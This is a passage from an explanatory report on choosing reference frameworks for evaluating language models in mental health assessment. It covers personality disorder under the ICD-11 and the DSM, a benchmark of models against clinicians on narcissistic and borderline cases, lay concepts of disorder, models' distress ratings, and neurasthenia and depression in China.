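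As a more direct check, Lin suggests scoring the same speech against reworded items, then scoring different people against the same items. If rewording alone changes the symptom map, much of the map came from the questionnaire. Developers can also test pairs of symptoms, such as insomnia and physical complaints, for which similarity in wording is known not to match how closely patients' answers are related. A model that groups these correctly must have used something besides the similarity of the two descriptions, although it may have learned the link from a textbook.

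To support claims about individual patients, the developer should pair each person's scores with that person's own answers, repeat the analysis with the answers shuffled, and ideally compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as later diagnoses or treatment. Testing reversed statements, such as "I sleep well", would show whether the model detects insomnia or just any mention of sleep.

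These checks all take the reference framework as given, so the framework needs testing too. Adding columns for hallucinations, delusions and mania to the Reddit matrix would mean coding only 51 more cells for the 17 mental health communities. If the RSA of 0.712 then rose or fell sharply, the original figure would have depended heavily on a symptom list that leaves out psychosis, even for schizophrenia.

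## Personality disorder under two official manuals

A personality disorder is a lasting disturbance in someone's sense of self or relationships. A psychiatrist who follows the DSM-5-TR can diagnose narcissistic personality disorder, but the World Health Organization dropped that diagnosis, along with nearly every other type of personality disorder, in the ICD-11. The two manuals therefore differ in which personality disorder diagnoses they include, whereas for PTSD they list different symptoms for the same diagnosis.

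### One diagnosis or ten

Under the ICD-11, a clinician first decides whether the patient has a personality disorder, then grades it as mild, moderate or severe. *Application of the ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* (Bach and First, 2018) describes the grades. Someone with a mild disorder has problems in many relationships or at work but maintains some relationships or work roles. Someone with a severe disorder has problems in nearly every relationship and often harms themselves or others.

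The clinician can then add any of five traits: negative affectivity (frequent, intense negative emotions), detachment (keeping people at a distance), dissociality (disregard for others' rights and feelings), disinhibition (acting rashly) and anankastia (rigid perfectionism). The clinician can also add a "borderline pattern" for impulsive people whose relationships, self-image and emotions are unstable. This requires five of nine features adapted from the DSM-5's borderline personality disorder, so one of the old types remains almost unchanged.

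The main text of the DSM-5-TR keeps ten types of personality disorder, including borderline, narcissistic, avoidant and dependent. A later section offers an alternative that mixes types with dimensions. A diagnosis under this alternative requires at least moderate impairment and at least one pathological trait. The clinician can then name one of six types or, if none fits, just record the traits.

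The DSM's alternative is quite close to the ICD-11, but the two use the same words for different grades of severity. In Bach and First's conversion table, "moderate impairment" in the DSM's alternative corresponds to a "mild" personality disorder in the ICD-11, and "severe impairment" to a "moderate" one. A model could therefore assess a patient correctly and still be one grade off if the scale wasn't specified.

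### How the manuals came apart

*ICD-11 Personality Disorders* (Mulder, 2021) is an account by a member of the committee that rewrote the ICD's section on personality disorders. When the committee began work in 2010, the official system had ten types and around 80 criteria, and most clinicians ignored it. They diagnosed personality disorder less than a quarter as often as systematic reviews found it. When they did, they mostly used borderline, antisocial or "not otherwise specified". Research had also shown that severity predicted suffering and poor functioning better than type did. The committee therefore proposed abolishing all the types.

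Most clinicians seemed to like the idea, but many researchers didn't. Shortly before the WHO approved the new manual, three professional societies protested, mainly about the loss of borderline personality disorder, and the borderline pattern qualifier was the compromise. Narcissistic personality disorder got no similar qualifier. The committee still believed that severity and traits fully described patients with borderline personality disorder, and some of its members have since called the qualifier redundant, according to *The Fate of Borderline Pathology in Dimensional Classification Systems*. The borderline criteria are as loose as the DSM's criteria for depression. *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* counts 256 ways to meet them.

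The Americans nearly adopted a dimensional model first. The DSM-5 work group recommended one, but the American Psychiatric Association's trustees decided in December 2012 to keep the ten types. *The role of identity* attributes the decision to political controversies. Clark (2025), in *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, thinks the delay was probably for the best, because nobody had fully tested the new model and most psychiatrists would have found it unfamiliar.

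A second attempt is now under way. *DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders* (Psychiatric News, 2024) reports that a workgroup chaired by Clark wants to replace the types with a single diagnosis. Oldham, a member of the workgroup, wrote in *Personality Disorders Update* (2025) that the steering committee had approved a draft but the association had not yet made its final decision.

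Some countries that use the ICD have not yet adopted the ICD-11. King, Bach and Kim (2026) report in *Annual Report 2025 WPA Section of Personality Disorder* that Scotland already uses it, that Finland and Sweden are preparing to adopt it by 2027, and that Denmark, Norway and Germany will follow somewhat later. For now, a developer who knows that a hospital uses the ICD still has to ask which edition.

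### What changes for one patient

One of Bach and First's cases is a 36-year-old man with panic attacks and recurrent depression. He had almost no friends at school, and he still avoids intimacy for fear of criticism and rejection. But he has a permanent job and a couple of relationships besides those with his two brothers. His psychiatric evaluation, which used the old ICD-10, diagnosed avoidant and dependent personality disorders. He would probably get both diagnoses under the DSM-5-TR's main text, which also includes both types. Under the ICD-11 he has one diagnosis, mild personality disorder with negative affectivity and detachment. The DSM's alternative model has no dependent type, so a clinician using it might diagnose avoidant personality disorder or only list his traits.

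The ICD-11 grade also reflects his progress. Bach and First think he would probably have had a moderate disorder when he was younger and practically friendless. They suggest that severity could guide how much treatment a patient gets and traits could guide what kind, but say researchers still need to test this.

He has a personality disorder under every one of these schemes, which seems typical. Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024), in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*, compared the DSM-5's two models and found that they identify largely the same people. Clark is not neutral, given her role in the workgroup, and the study did not include the ICD-11. The two PTSD definitions, in contrast, agreed on only about half of the people who met either.

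The choice of framework may also affect a clinician's judgement. In an earlier experiment, clinicians read about a patient with "vulnerable" narcissism, the shy and easily wounded kind, and were more likely to diagnose borderline personality disorder if the patient was a woman. In *Gender bias in assessing narcissistic personality*, Green, Day and colleagues (2024) had 157 clinicians rate such patients under ICD-11 and found no significant difference in severity between men and women. The two experiments used different clinicians, so the comparison is only suggestive.

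### Seven life stories

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic et al., 2025) tested models and clinicians under both approaches. The study used transcripts of seven Polish life-story interviews, each 50 to 70 minutes long. Three were with patients with borderline personality disorder, three with patients with narcissistic personality disorder, and one with a healthy volunteer. Two psychiatrists and two psychologists had confirmed each patient's diagnosis.

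Six other clinicians (three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years' experience) read the transcripts without knowing the diagnoses. They named a disorder in their own words or reported none, and rated severity from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The researchers gave the same task to 16 models, counting variants with different reasoning settings separately, and ran each model three times per case.

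The clinicians hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.11 for the diagnosis. Agreement on severity was a little better, at 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that counts small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.54 in the DSM-5 field trials, but the clinicians in those trials had met their patients.

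On average, the clinicians named the right disorder in 3.6 of the seven cases (51.4%) and gave the right severity in 2.5 (35.7%). One of the six declined to give definite diagnoses, so the first figure covers only five people. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro was best at naming the disorder, with 15 of 21 trials correct (71.4%), and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was best at severity, with 14 of 21 (66.7%). Together, these two models averaged 65.5% across both tasks, compared with 43.6% for the clinicians.

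That comparison is between the best two of 16 models and the average clinician. Across all 16, the models named the right disorder in about 56% of trials, only slightly better than the clinicians. The percentages correct for each kind of case, shown in the table, are more informative.

| Cases and task | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline: naming the disorder | 66.7 | 97.9 |
| Borderline: rating severity | 38.9 | 45.1 |
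| Narcissistic: naming the disorder | 33.3 | 3.5 |
| Narcissistic: rating severity | 22.2 | 41.0 |
| Healthy volunteer: finding no disorder | 60.0 | 87.5 |

The models correctly diagnosed narcissistic patients in five of 144 trials (3.5%), and all five correct answers came from the two Gemini models. Narcissistic patients account for 139 of the models' 148 wrong diagnoses. Twelve of the 16 models scored 12 out of 21 on naming, which is the score a model gets if it always recognises the borderline patients and the healthy volunteer and always misses the narcissistic patients. Such a model would typically answer "avoidant", "borderline" or "no disorder" for the narcissistic patients.

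### Why the severity score looks better

Suppose a model reads the story of a moderately impaired narcissistic patient and answers "avoidant personality disorder, moderate". The answer is wrong under any scheme that names types, but right if only severity counts. The models' worst failure involves a type that the ICD-11 has dropped, while the type they recognise best is the one it kept as an optional pattern.

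But severity is only part of an ICD-11 description, and the study did not score traits, which might have exposed the mistake for some patients. When Green's clinicians read about a grandiose narcissist, 92% chose dissociality and 35% chose detachment. For a vulnerable narcissist, 95% chose negative affectivity, 73% detachment and 13% dissociality. Negative affectivity and detachment are also the main traits that Bach and First list for avoidant personality disorder. A model that mistook a grandiose narcissist for an avoidant patient would therefore probably get the traits wrong too, but if it made the same mistake with a vulnerable narcissist, it might get them right.

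The 41% is also less impressive than it looks. Drożdż and colleagues chose patients to represent mild, moderate and severe impairment. If each disorder had one patient at each level, as the design suggests, a model that always answered "moderate" would rate a third of the narcissistic patients correctly. The models did somewhat better, but on only three patients. The clinicians' 22% is four correct ratings out of 18.

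The two answer keys also had different sources: four professionals had agreed on each patient's diagnosis, but the severity levels came from a questionnaire that patients filled in about themselves. The ICD-11 counts an inaccurate view of oneself as part of the disturbance, so a grandiose patient may well report less impairment than a clinician would see. A clinician who correctly rated the impairment as more severe would then be marked wrong. For a different self-report scale, written for the ICD-11, Clark cites correlations of about 0.6 with clinicians' ratings, so the two can differ considerably. The models may have been better than the clinicians at judging severity, or only better at predicting what patients say about themselves.

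### Old labels and the word "narcissism"

Drożdż and colleagues suggest that because the older types are so common in everyday writing, they may outweigh newer dimensional thinking in what models learn. They point out that the models were better at naming disorders than at rating severity. But naming was the easier test. Answering "borderline" every time would score three out of seven, while answering "moderate" every time would probably score two. The prompt also asked for a type first, so the results can't show which framework a model would use by default. And the models used words such as "severity", "moderate" and "chronic" more than the clinicians did when justifying their answers, so they had the vocabulary of severity.

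The popularity of a label also can't explain why models avoided "narcissistic", which is a common word. The researchers' second explanation is that companies train models on human feedback, which tends to reward agreeable answers, and calling someone a narcissist is disagreeable. On this view, the models detected the problem, as their severity ratings suggest, but avoided the stigmatising name. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since it wrongly found no disorder in ten of 21 trials.

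There are reasons to doubt this explanation, though. As explained above, the severity ratings are weak evidence that the models detected anything. The prompt also told each model to assess a text as a mental health professional, so the patient wasn't the user, whom a model might tend to please. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder all three times in one patient and never in the other two patients. A model that always avoided the word "narcissistic" wouldn't produce that pattern, although a model with a weaker tendency to avoid it might use it when the evidence was strong enough. The clinicians also missed two-thirds of the narcissistic cases, and they hadn't been trained to be agreeable in this way.

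The models may simply have made a familiar diagnostic mistake. If some of the three patients had vulnerable narcissism, their stories would have been full of shame and withdrawal, and "avoidant" or "borderline" would be an understandable error. Drożdż and colleagues don't report which kind of narcissism the patients had.

Models may still be avoiding the word "narcissism", and researchers could test this fairly easily. They could ask a model to rate each patient's grandiosity, entitlement and lack of empathy separately, without mentioning narcissism. If it rated all three highly and still diagnosed avoidant personality disorder, avoidance of the word would be the better explanation. They could also rewrite the stories in the third person and see whether the diagnosis changed. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) suggests that models may detect narcissistic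 tendencies reliably, but also notes that most research in this area uses English-language data from Western populations, whereas these interviews were in Polish.

### How far the result goes

The researchers defend using only seven cases on the grounds that each clinician spent about five hours on each one, but one unusual patient could change any of these percentages considerably. The clinicians also had only transcripts, without the tone of voice or behaviour they would normally rely on. They marked 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, an option the models never chose.

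The correct diagnoses follow the ICD-10, which the WHO has since replaced, and even that edition listed narcissistic personality disorder only under "other". All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may behave quite differently, but no later study seems to have repeated the test with them. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared models with clinicians on the broader task of assessing symptoms.

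If the American Psychiatric Association approves the single diagnosis, "narcissistic" may disappear from the DSM's main list as well. A benchmark that followed the manuals and scored only severity would then miss the mistake that accounted for most of the models' wrong diagnoses in Poland. A therapist would still want to know whether a patient avoids people out of fear or looks down on them, so the benchmark would need to score traits too.

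## What the public counts as a disorder

The DSM-5 lists insomnia as a mental disorder but not jealousy. When Tse et al. (2023) described both to Americans without naming them, participants on average rated jealousy as a disorder but not insomnia. A developer therefore has to decide whether a good model should use the public's concept of disorder or correct it.

### Sixty-one descriptions

Tse et al. wrote 61 vignettes, each a few sentences about an unnamed person. Thirty-seven described DSM-5 disorders from all parts of the manual. The other 24 described conditions and traits such as selfishness, chronic lateness, migraine and midlife crisis, as well as syndromes known mainly in particular cultures and four conditions that the DSM-5 lists only as candidates for further study.

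The 600 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, but only 62 rated their agreement that each person had a "mental disorder", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three other groups of about the same size did the same for "mental illness", "mental health problem" or "psychological issue". The remaining 339 rated features of the conditions, such as how distressing or rare they seemed.

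If an average above 3.5 means yes, the participants counted 35 of the 61 conditions as mental disorders. That is close to the DSM's 37, but they were often different conditions. The participants left out 11 DSM-5 disorders, including insomnia, social anxiety disorder, gender dysphoria and delirium. They included nine conditions from outside the manual, such as jealousy, low self-esteem, internet gaming disorder and hikikomori, a form of extreme social withdrawal. (Tse et al. put this second number at 11, but their list includes two conditions that their own table counts as DSM-5 disorders, and only nine fits the total of 35.)

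The public and the manual therefore agreed on 41 conditions: 26 that both count as disorders and 15 that neither does. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 31, so kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{41-31.5}{61-31.5}\approx0.32.$$

This level of agreement is about as low as the 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 field trials, though those trials measured agreement on patients' diagnoses rather than on which conditions count as disorders. The DSM-5 disorders got higher ratings on average, but inclusion in the manual accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings.

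The features that people saw in a condition predicted the ratings much better. Tse et al. reduced the 11 features to four dimensions, which together explained 73% of the variation in ratings averaged over many people. Harm (distress, impairment, severity and the need for treatment) mattered most, followed by rarity. Ratings were also somewhat higher for conditions that carried stigma or blame, and for those that people attributed to life experiences rather than biology. The four dimensions would predict any one person's ratings less well than the averages.

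The DSM-5's definition of a disorder also includes harm, but not rarity. Many people feel nervous at parties, which may be why social anxiety disorder fell below the midpoint. Most of the other rejected disorders were bodily complaints, such as insomnia and restless legs. The question was about *mental* disorders, so someone who considers restless legs a neurological problem is not obviously mistaken.

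Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of vignettes. The DSM's editors had set aside three of the nine extra conditions for further study. One of these was a form of lasting grief, and the 2022 edition includes a similar diagnosis. The public's answer about grief was therefore wrong under the manual that Tse et al. used, but it is closer to right under the 2022 edition.

Three of the four labels, "mental disorder", "mental illness" and "mental health problem", were practically interchangeable, with correlations of 0.97 between their ratings. "Psychological issue" was broader, covering 43 of the 61 conditions, including some that people saw as less harmful and more common. A chatbot that tells someone they may have a "psychological issue" will probably sound less alarming than one that mentions a "mental illness", while replacing "mental illness" with "mental health problem" would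 make little difference.

### A widening concept

The DSM's own concept of disorder has grown, so it is hardly a fixed standard for judging the public's. Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, describes two kinds of growth, which psychologists now call concept creep. In horizontal creep, a concept extends to new kinds of phenomena, as when the DSM-III added social phobia and sexual dysfunctions. In vertical creep, it extends to milder cases. For example, the DSM-III required a traumatic event outside the range of usual human experience for a diagnosis of PTSD, but its first revision also accepted threats to relatives or friends and seeing someone else seriously injured.

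The number of diagnoses rose from 106 in the first DSM to over 300 in the DSM-IV-TR. Haslam doesn't treat this as proof of creep, because much of the increase came from splitting old diagnoses into several new ones.

Laypeople also differ in how broad their concepts are. *Do you have a mental illness?* (Tse and Haslam, 2024) surveyed 474 American adults and found that 42% believed they currently had a mental disorder, most of whom had a professional diagnosis. Distress was the strongest predictor of reporting a disorder, followed by a broad concept of mental illness. Among people in equal distress, those with broader concepts were substantially more likely to report a disorder. People who had only diagnosed themselves had especially broad concepts.

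This doesn't show that broad concepts cause self-diagnosis, as Tse and Haslam say. Someone who receives a diagnosis may afterwards notice disorders everywhere. It also doesn't show whether people with broad concepts see illness where there is none or people with narrow ones miss it. In *What is a Mental Disorder?*, Tse (2024) found that self-diagnosis in turn predicted seeking help, which is good for anyone who needed it.

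Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, suspect that people have become better at recognising mental illness when it is present but perhaps worse at recognising its absence. If so, a developer who used today's lay concepts as a reference framework would reward a model for both tendencies. Even a well-meant label can have drawbacks. In an experiment described in Scimex's *How does a mental health diagnosis change the way we perceive people?* (2024), participants who were given a diagnostic label for a person with relatively mild problems were more sympathetic, but also more inclined to think that the problems would persist.

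### Which problems go together

People can have odd views about what counts as a disorder and still know which problems tend to occur together. *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* tested this knowledge. The researchers wrote a new questionnaire covering 71 dimensions of mental health problems, so that neither the participants nor the language models could have seen it before. They factor-analysed the answers of 780 people to find which problems actually occurred together.

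To find out which problems society *thinks* go together, the researchers used language models, because these models have learned from text by millions of people. They factor-analysed the similarities between the items' embeddings from two models, and separately had ChatGPT sort the items into groups. Society's concepts matched 77% of the factors in people's answers. The 16 mismatches appeared whichever method was used. The researchers suggest that society had grouped or separated these problems by how they look on the surface and overlooked the psychological mechanisms behind them. A surface comparison misses links like the one Kojima and colleagues found between insomnia and physical complaints.

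A 77% match is much better than the vignette study might suggest, since agreement between the public and the DSM-5 there was not far above chance. Lay people seem to be better at grouping problems than at deciding which ones are disorders. But the 77% may overstate how well the public does, because the models' representation of what society thinks includes what psychiatrists think. Some of the match may also come from the wording of the items, even in a new questionnaire.

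The mismatches are a more serious problem for a developer than their number suggests. Averaging over enough people removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that come from a shared habit, such as judging by surface resemblance. A model scored against lay concepts would score higher for repeating these shared mistakes, and the developer would need another reference framework to identify them.

### How models read ordinary distress

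Lay judgements can still reveal something about a model that a diagnostic manual can't. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) paid 321 people to rate the distress in 1,198 Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate and above. The posts came from six communities, for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Members of the relevant group rated each post knowing which community it came from, while non-members saw only the text. The study used the members' combined ratings as its reference framework.

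Insiders and outsiders gave similar judgments overall. Both groups found distress in about 77% of the posts, and individual insiders matched their community's verdict only slightly more often than outsiders did (82.3% against 80.5%). Most of the posts came from a search for emotional language, which anyone can recognise. The differences were larger in 240 posts drawn at random. Fathers were much more likely than outsiders to see distress in posts from the fathers' forum. Outsiders thought 86.3% of the veterans' posts asked for support, while veterans thought 62.7% did, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests.

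The researchers then gave the posts to language models. When the community saw no distress or mild distress, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) matched the community's rating 31–44% of the time, and when they didn't match, they mostly rated the distress higher. The table shows the percentage of all posts that each rater placed above or below the community's level.

| Rater | Too high | Too low |
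|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 42 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 23 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6 | 33.7 |
| Human outsiders (combined) | 18 | 19 |

Some of the upward error comes from the scale itself, because any error on a post that the community rated "none" must be too high. The search for emotional language may have added to the error, since the open-weight models' accuracy at the lower levels rose from 44% to 54% in the random posts. But human outsiders using the same scale on the same posts erred about equally in both directions, so a lack of inside knowledge doesn't explain why the open-weight models so often rate distress too high.

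The commercial models were less alike. GPT-5 was balanced overall, though it also overrated posts at the lower end. Claude Opus 4 more often missed distress that the community saw. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

A developer could easily have missed these tendencies, because the best models agreed with the communities fairly well. Aquilina and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three levels of distress equal weight. GPT-5 scored 0.615, while the median insider scored 0.567. But a model that leans one way does so with every user, whereas insiders err in different directions, so a user who asks several friends will hear several opinions.

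Naming the community and asking the open-weight models to take its perspective, in some runs with examples, helped only a little. The models overrated distress less often in all six communities, but they also underrated it more often. In the women's forum, the share of posts they rated too low rose from 8% to 17%.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, found a similar tendency in models' reasoning. They gave eight models descriptions of people and asked questions such as how willing the model would be to have the person marry into the family. In the control description, John sometimes feels worried or a little sad, or has trouble sleeping, but nothing much is wrong in his life and he gets along well with others. One model answered "probably willing", which would pass a multiple-choice test for stigma, but its reasoning cited John's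 "emotional struggles" and recommended caution.

Each model answered 42 questions about this control case. In Sankar and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning received 18 tags for stigma, and the other models' reasoning received between 40 and 58. The most common tag was for treating normal behaviour as a symptom. Models did this more when the prompt told them to act as a therapist, so developers may be encouraging it with an instruction they meant to be helpful.

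The comparison between models calls for some caution because Claude Opus 4.5 also did the tagging. Its tags closely matched human annotations on 100 test examples, but it could still be more lenient with reasoning like its own. The researchers work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company.

The researchers' choice of reference framework also affects the results. The tag for treating normal behaviour as a symptom was the most common one for eating disorders and bipolar disorder too, although those descriptions were of people with symptoms of the disorders. A model that correctly recognised an eating disorder under the DSM-5 could still receive a tag for stigma. The tag makes much more sense for John, whom the researchers meant to be well.

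Expert criteria may restrain models from overdiagnosing. PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* describes a study from the University of California San Francisco in which chatbots gave too many diagnoses without structured guidance. The researchers reduced the false positives by adding decision trees based on experts' knowledge. A rule that requires five symptoms for two weeks gives a model a basis for withholding a diagnosis, even though critics often accuse the manuals of turning ordinary life into illness.

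### Knowing a concept and agreeing with it

The best argument for lay concepts is that users have to understand the answer. Someone who thinks of insomnia as a bodily problem may stop listening when a chatbot calls it a mental disorder. Tse et al. point out that people decide whether to seek help based on their own concepts, not professionals'. Communities also know their own norms, so veterans can tell when another veteran is only describing a hard year, which an outsider may mistake for a request for help.

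Both arguments support a model that can identify what the public counts as a disorder, which it can do without applying the same standard in its own assessments. A good doctor can tell that a patient doesn't regard insomnia as a mental problem, choose her words accordingly, and still treat the insomnia. A developer could test these abilities separately by asking the model to predict how the public would rate a vignette and then asking for its own assessment. A single score for agreement with the public would mix the two.

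Agreeing with the public is risky partly because of stigma. In the vignette study, people were more likely to call a condition a disorder if they blamed the person for it or thought that others would avoid the person. A model that reproduced those ratings might learn to treat blame as evidence of illness. It would also miss conditions that the public doesn't count as disorders. Social anxiety disorder can keep someone out of work for years, and a chatbot that took the average American's view might tell them that they are just shy.

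Members of the public also differ in what they count as a disorder, so a model cannot agree with all of them. Tse and Haslam found broader concepts of disorder among younger and more politically progressive people. Averages over a whole population hide such differences, as well as the views of people furthest from the average.

### Users who read atypically

*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) is about people in psychiatric distress, who are more likely than others to interpret words in unusual ways. A language model's responses suit the way most people use and understand language, so they are usually appropriate. But they may not suit people in distress, who are among the people a mental health chatbot is for. For example, someone with paranoia might take "Do everyone a favour, please", a mild request to most readers, as an invitation to suicide.

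Suppose a user writes that the cartel is after him and asks what to do. For most people who wrote this, the reasonable advice would be to call the police or hide. If he has paranoid schizophrenia, the same advice confirms his delusion. He may be happy with it, so his satisfaction doesn't show whether the answer was good for him.

Garcia and colleagues argue that the model would need more than a better grasp of the truth. Even if it knew there was no cartel, it would still have to choose whether to acknowledge the man's fear, gently challenge his belief or change the subject. Psychiatrists use all three, depending on how much the patient trusts them and how agitated he is.

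To address this, developers could train a model on conversations with psychiatric patients. That would help with what Garcia and colleagues call the "typically atypical", such as patients with a common form of paranoia, but it could still fail individual patients. They give the example of someone whose paranoia follows disruptions to routine. Heavy snow has closed the only shop nearby, the medication is running low, and the partner who usually helps is stranded at work. A model trained on many anxious patients might suggest calling the partner, but that would only remind this patient of being alone. The model could ask for more details, but a person in a crisis may be unable to give them. Constant monitoring might supply them, but it would seriously reduce the patient's privacy and could itself frighten someone with paranoia.

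They conclude that developers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and they propose releasing chatbots in stages. A chatbot might first support people with mild depression or anxiety under close clinical supervision. Developers would then test it on neighbouring groups and allow wider use only for groups and settings in which it had worked. They would keep monitoring it so that they could withdraw permission if problems appeared.

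The argument rests mainly on hypothetical cases, so it can't show how often such misunderstandings happen or how well current models avoid them. A model doesn't have to give the most common reply to a sentence about a cartel, and developers can train it to ask a question first. But the objection is a strong reason not to use average lay judgements as the only reference framework, because most of the people who make those judgements read things in the usual way. The objection also applies to expert taxonomies, since a correct diagnosis of schizophrenia would not determine which of the three replies the model should choose.

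It also complicates the findings about overdiagnosis. John needs a model that treats an ordinary remark as ordinary, while the man who fears the cartel needs one that treats his remark as a possible symptom. A developer who simply made a model less likely to interpret remarks as symptoms would help John but could harm the other man.

### Could models change the public's concepts?

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave reasons to expect the public's concepts of disorder to change. As Tekin explains in *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects*, Hacking held that people who receive a psychiatric classification may come to see themselves and behave differently. Psychiatrists then have to revise the classification to fit these changes. Hacking called these looping effects, and they are why he thought that mental disorders are not natural kinds.

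Haslam suggests that the general concept of mental disorder could loop in the same way. In his hopeful version, a broader concept makes disorder seem common, so people talk about it more openly and seek treatment, and greater tolerance then lets the concept broaden further. In his gloomy version, people with a diagnosis come to think of their problem as a disease of the genes or brain, a belief that often goes with more stigma. He presents both as possibilities and has more evidence that the concept has changed than that the change has affected people.

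A chatbot could become part of such a loop. Suppose it tells a man like John that his bad nights may be a symptom of anxiety. He starts to describe himself as anxious, to friends and online. Some of what he writes becomes training text for later models, and he may also answer a survey about what counts as a disorder. A developer who uses that survey as a reference framework will find that the model matches the public better than before.

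An example based on the vignette study, with invented numbers, can show the size of the effect. The public counted 35 of the 61 conditions as disorders. A model that counted those 35 and ten more would agree with the public on 51 conditions, or 84%. If its users gradually came to count five of the extra ten as disorders, agreement would rise to 56 conditions, or 92%, without any change in the model.

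Nobody seems to have shown that this loop exists. Concept creep began decades before chatbots, and social media and awareness campaigns could easily have a larger influence. Models could also narrow the public's concept of disorder by reassuring people about ordinary sadness. The loop also depends on the link between broad concepts and self-diagnosis, which is only a correlation.

Researchers could test the idea by asking a new sample to rate the same 61 vignettes that Tse et al. used. Tse et al. submitted their paper in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, so their ratings come from a public that had hardly used chatbots. A change in the average ratings could have many causes, so a stronger test would randomly assign people to discuss everyday troubles with a chatbot, or not, for several months before rating the vignettes.

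Developers can protect their own measurements with less effort by keeping dated copies of the public's ratings and of their models. If a new model agrees with new ratings better than the old model agreed with old ones, they can also score the old model against the new ratings. If the old model agrees with the new ratings better than it did with the old ones, some of the apparent progress came from changes in the public's ratings.

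## Depression across cultures and languages

In 1980, a patient in China with headaches, exhaustion and poor sleep would often get a diagnosis of neurasthenia, or weakness of the nerves. That year the American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis in the third edition of the DSM. Most such patients met the new manual's criteria for major depression, although few complained of feeling depressed. Models that work in Chinese and English have presumably learned from both ways of diagnosing these patients.

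### Neurasthenia in Hunan

The American neurologist George Beard proposed neurasthenia as a diagnosis in 1869. According to *Commercialising everyday distress*, American doctors had largely abandoned it by the 1940s, partly because it was imprecise. By then it had reached China, probably through Japan. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia* explains that it lasted there after 1949 partly because Soviet psychiatrists also used it.

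The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman studied 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia at a clinic in Hunan. In *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982), he reports that 87 of them met the DSM-III criteria for major depression. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"*, report that 90% of these patients complained of headaches, 78% of insomnia, 73% of dizziness and 48% of pain. Only 9% reported depressed mood.

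Kleinman treated the depressed patients with antidepressants and judged that 70% improved substantially. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had depression all along. The drugs were tricyclics, which doctors also prescribe for chronic pain, and 44 of the 100 patients had undiagnosed chronic pain. While most patients' symptoms improved, far fewer patients felt that their problems at work, at home or at school had eased, and for three-quarters of the sample the social side of the illness mainly concerned work. Kleinman concluded that neurasthenia was best understood as a culturally shaped experience of illness. It sometimes resulted from depression or another disease, and was sometimes an accepted way of expressing and coping with distress.

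Many Chinese psychiatrists concluded instead that they had been misdiagnosing depression. After three decades of isolation from Western colleagues, they wanted to catch up, and the leading ones gradually replaced neurasthenia with depression. Two of Kleinman's own collaborators, Derson Young and Shuiyuan Xiao, dismissed his anthropology as "scratching outside the boot". Kleinman, an American, was arguing for the significance of a Chinese diagnosis against Chinese psychiatrists who wanted their field to follow international science. A developer who wanted a model to take "the Chinese view" would have to decide which side represented it.

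Survey results changed as well. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* describes a 1993 survey in which only 16 of 19,223 people in China (0.08%) had ever had a mood disorder. A 2006–07 survey in the city of Shenzhen put the lifetime rate of depression at 6.5%, according to *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*. Depression can hardly have become 80 times more common in 14 years. Some of the difference may come from surveying only one city, but much of it must come from how researchers defined depression and what people were willing to tell them. *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion* cites a lifetime rate of 3.4% in China, still well below the 12.8% in Europe and 20.6% in the United States, but the same doubts apply to these figures.

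### The category fallacy

Kleinman uses the term "category fallacy" for the underlying mistake of applying one culture's category to another without showing that it is valid there. In *Anthropology and Psychiatry*, Kleinman (1987) complains that cross-cultural researchers pay more attention to reliability (whether raters agree) than to validity (whether the category captures something real).

*Transcultural Psychiatry* describes how the psychiatrist Julian Leff took a list of Western emotional concepts to non-Western communities and found that their languages had fewer separate terms for these concepts. He inferred that the speakers were less psychologically differentiated. But if the list had been drawn up in those languages, English might have seemed just as short of separate terms.

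The re-diagnosis in Hunan could also have been done in reverse. If a Chinese psychiatrist had applied the criteria for neurasthenia at a clinic in Chicago, many depressed patients would have qualified, since most of them were tired and slept badly. She could have concluded that Americans suffer from neurasthenia and disguise it by talking about their feelings. Overlapping criteria can't show which diagnosis is better. That requires evidence from outside the criteria, and in Hunan such evidence was suggestive but incomplete.

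Some categories seem to apply fairly well across cultures. In a World Health Organization study from the same period, schizophrenia had broadly similar symptoms in different countries. The fallacy is to assume without checking that a category is valid elsewhere, though researchers who check may find that it is.

### What the DSM does about culture

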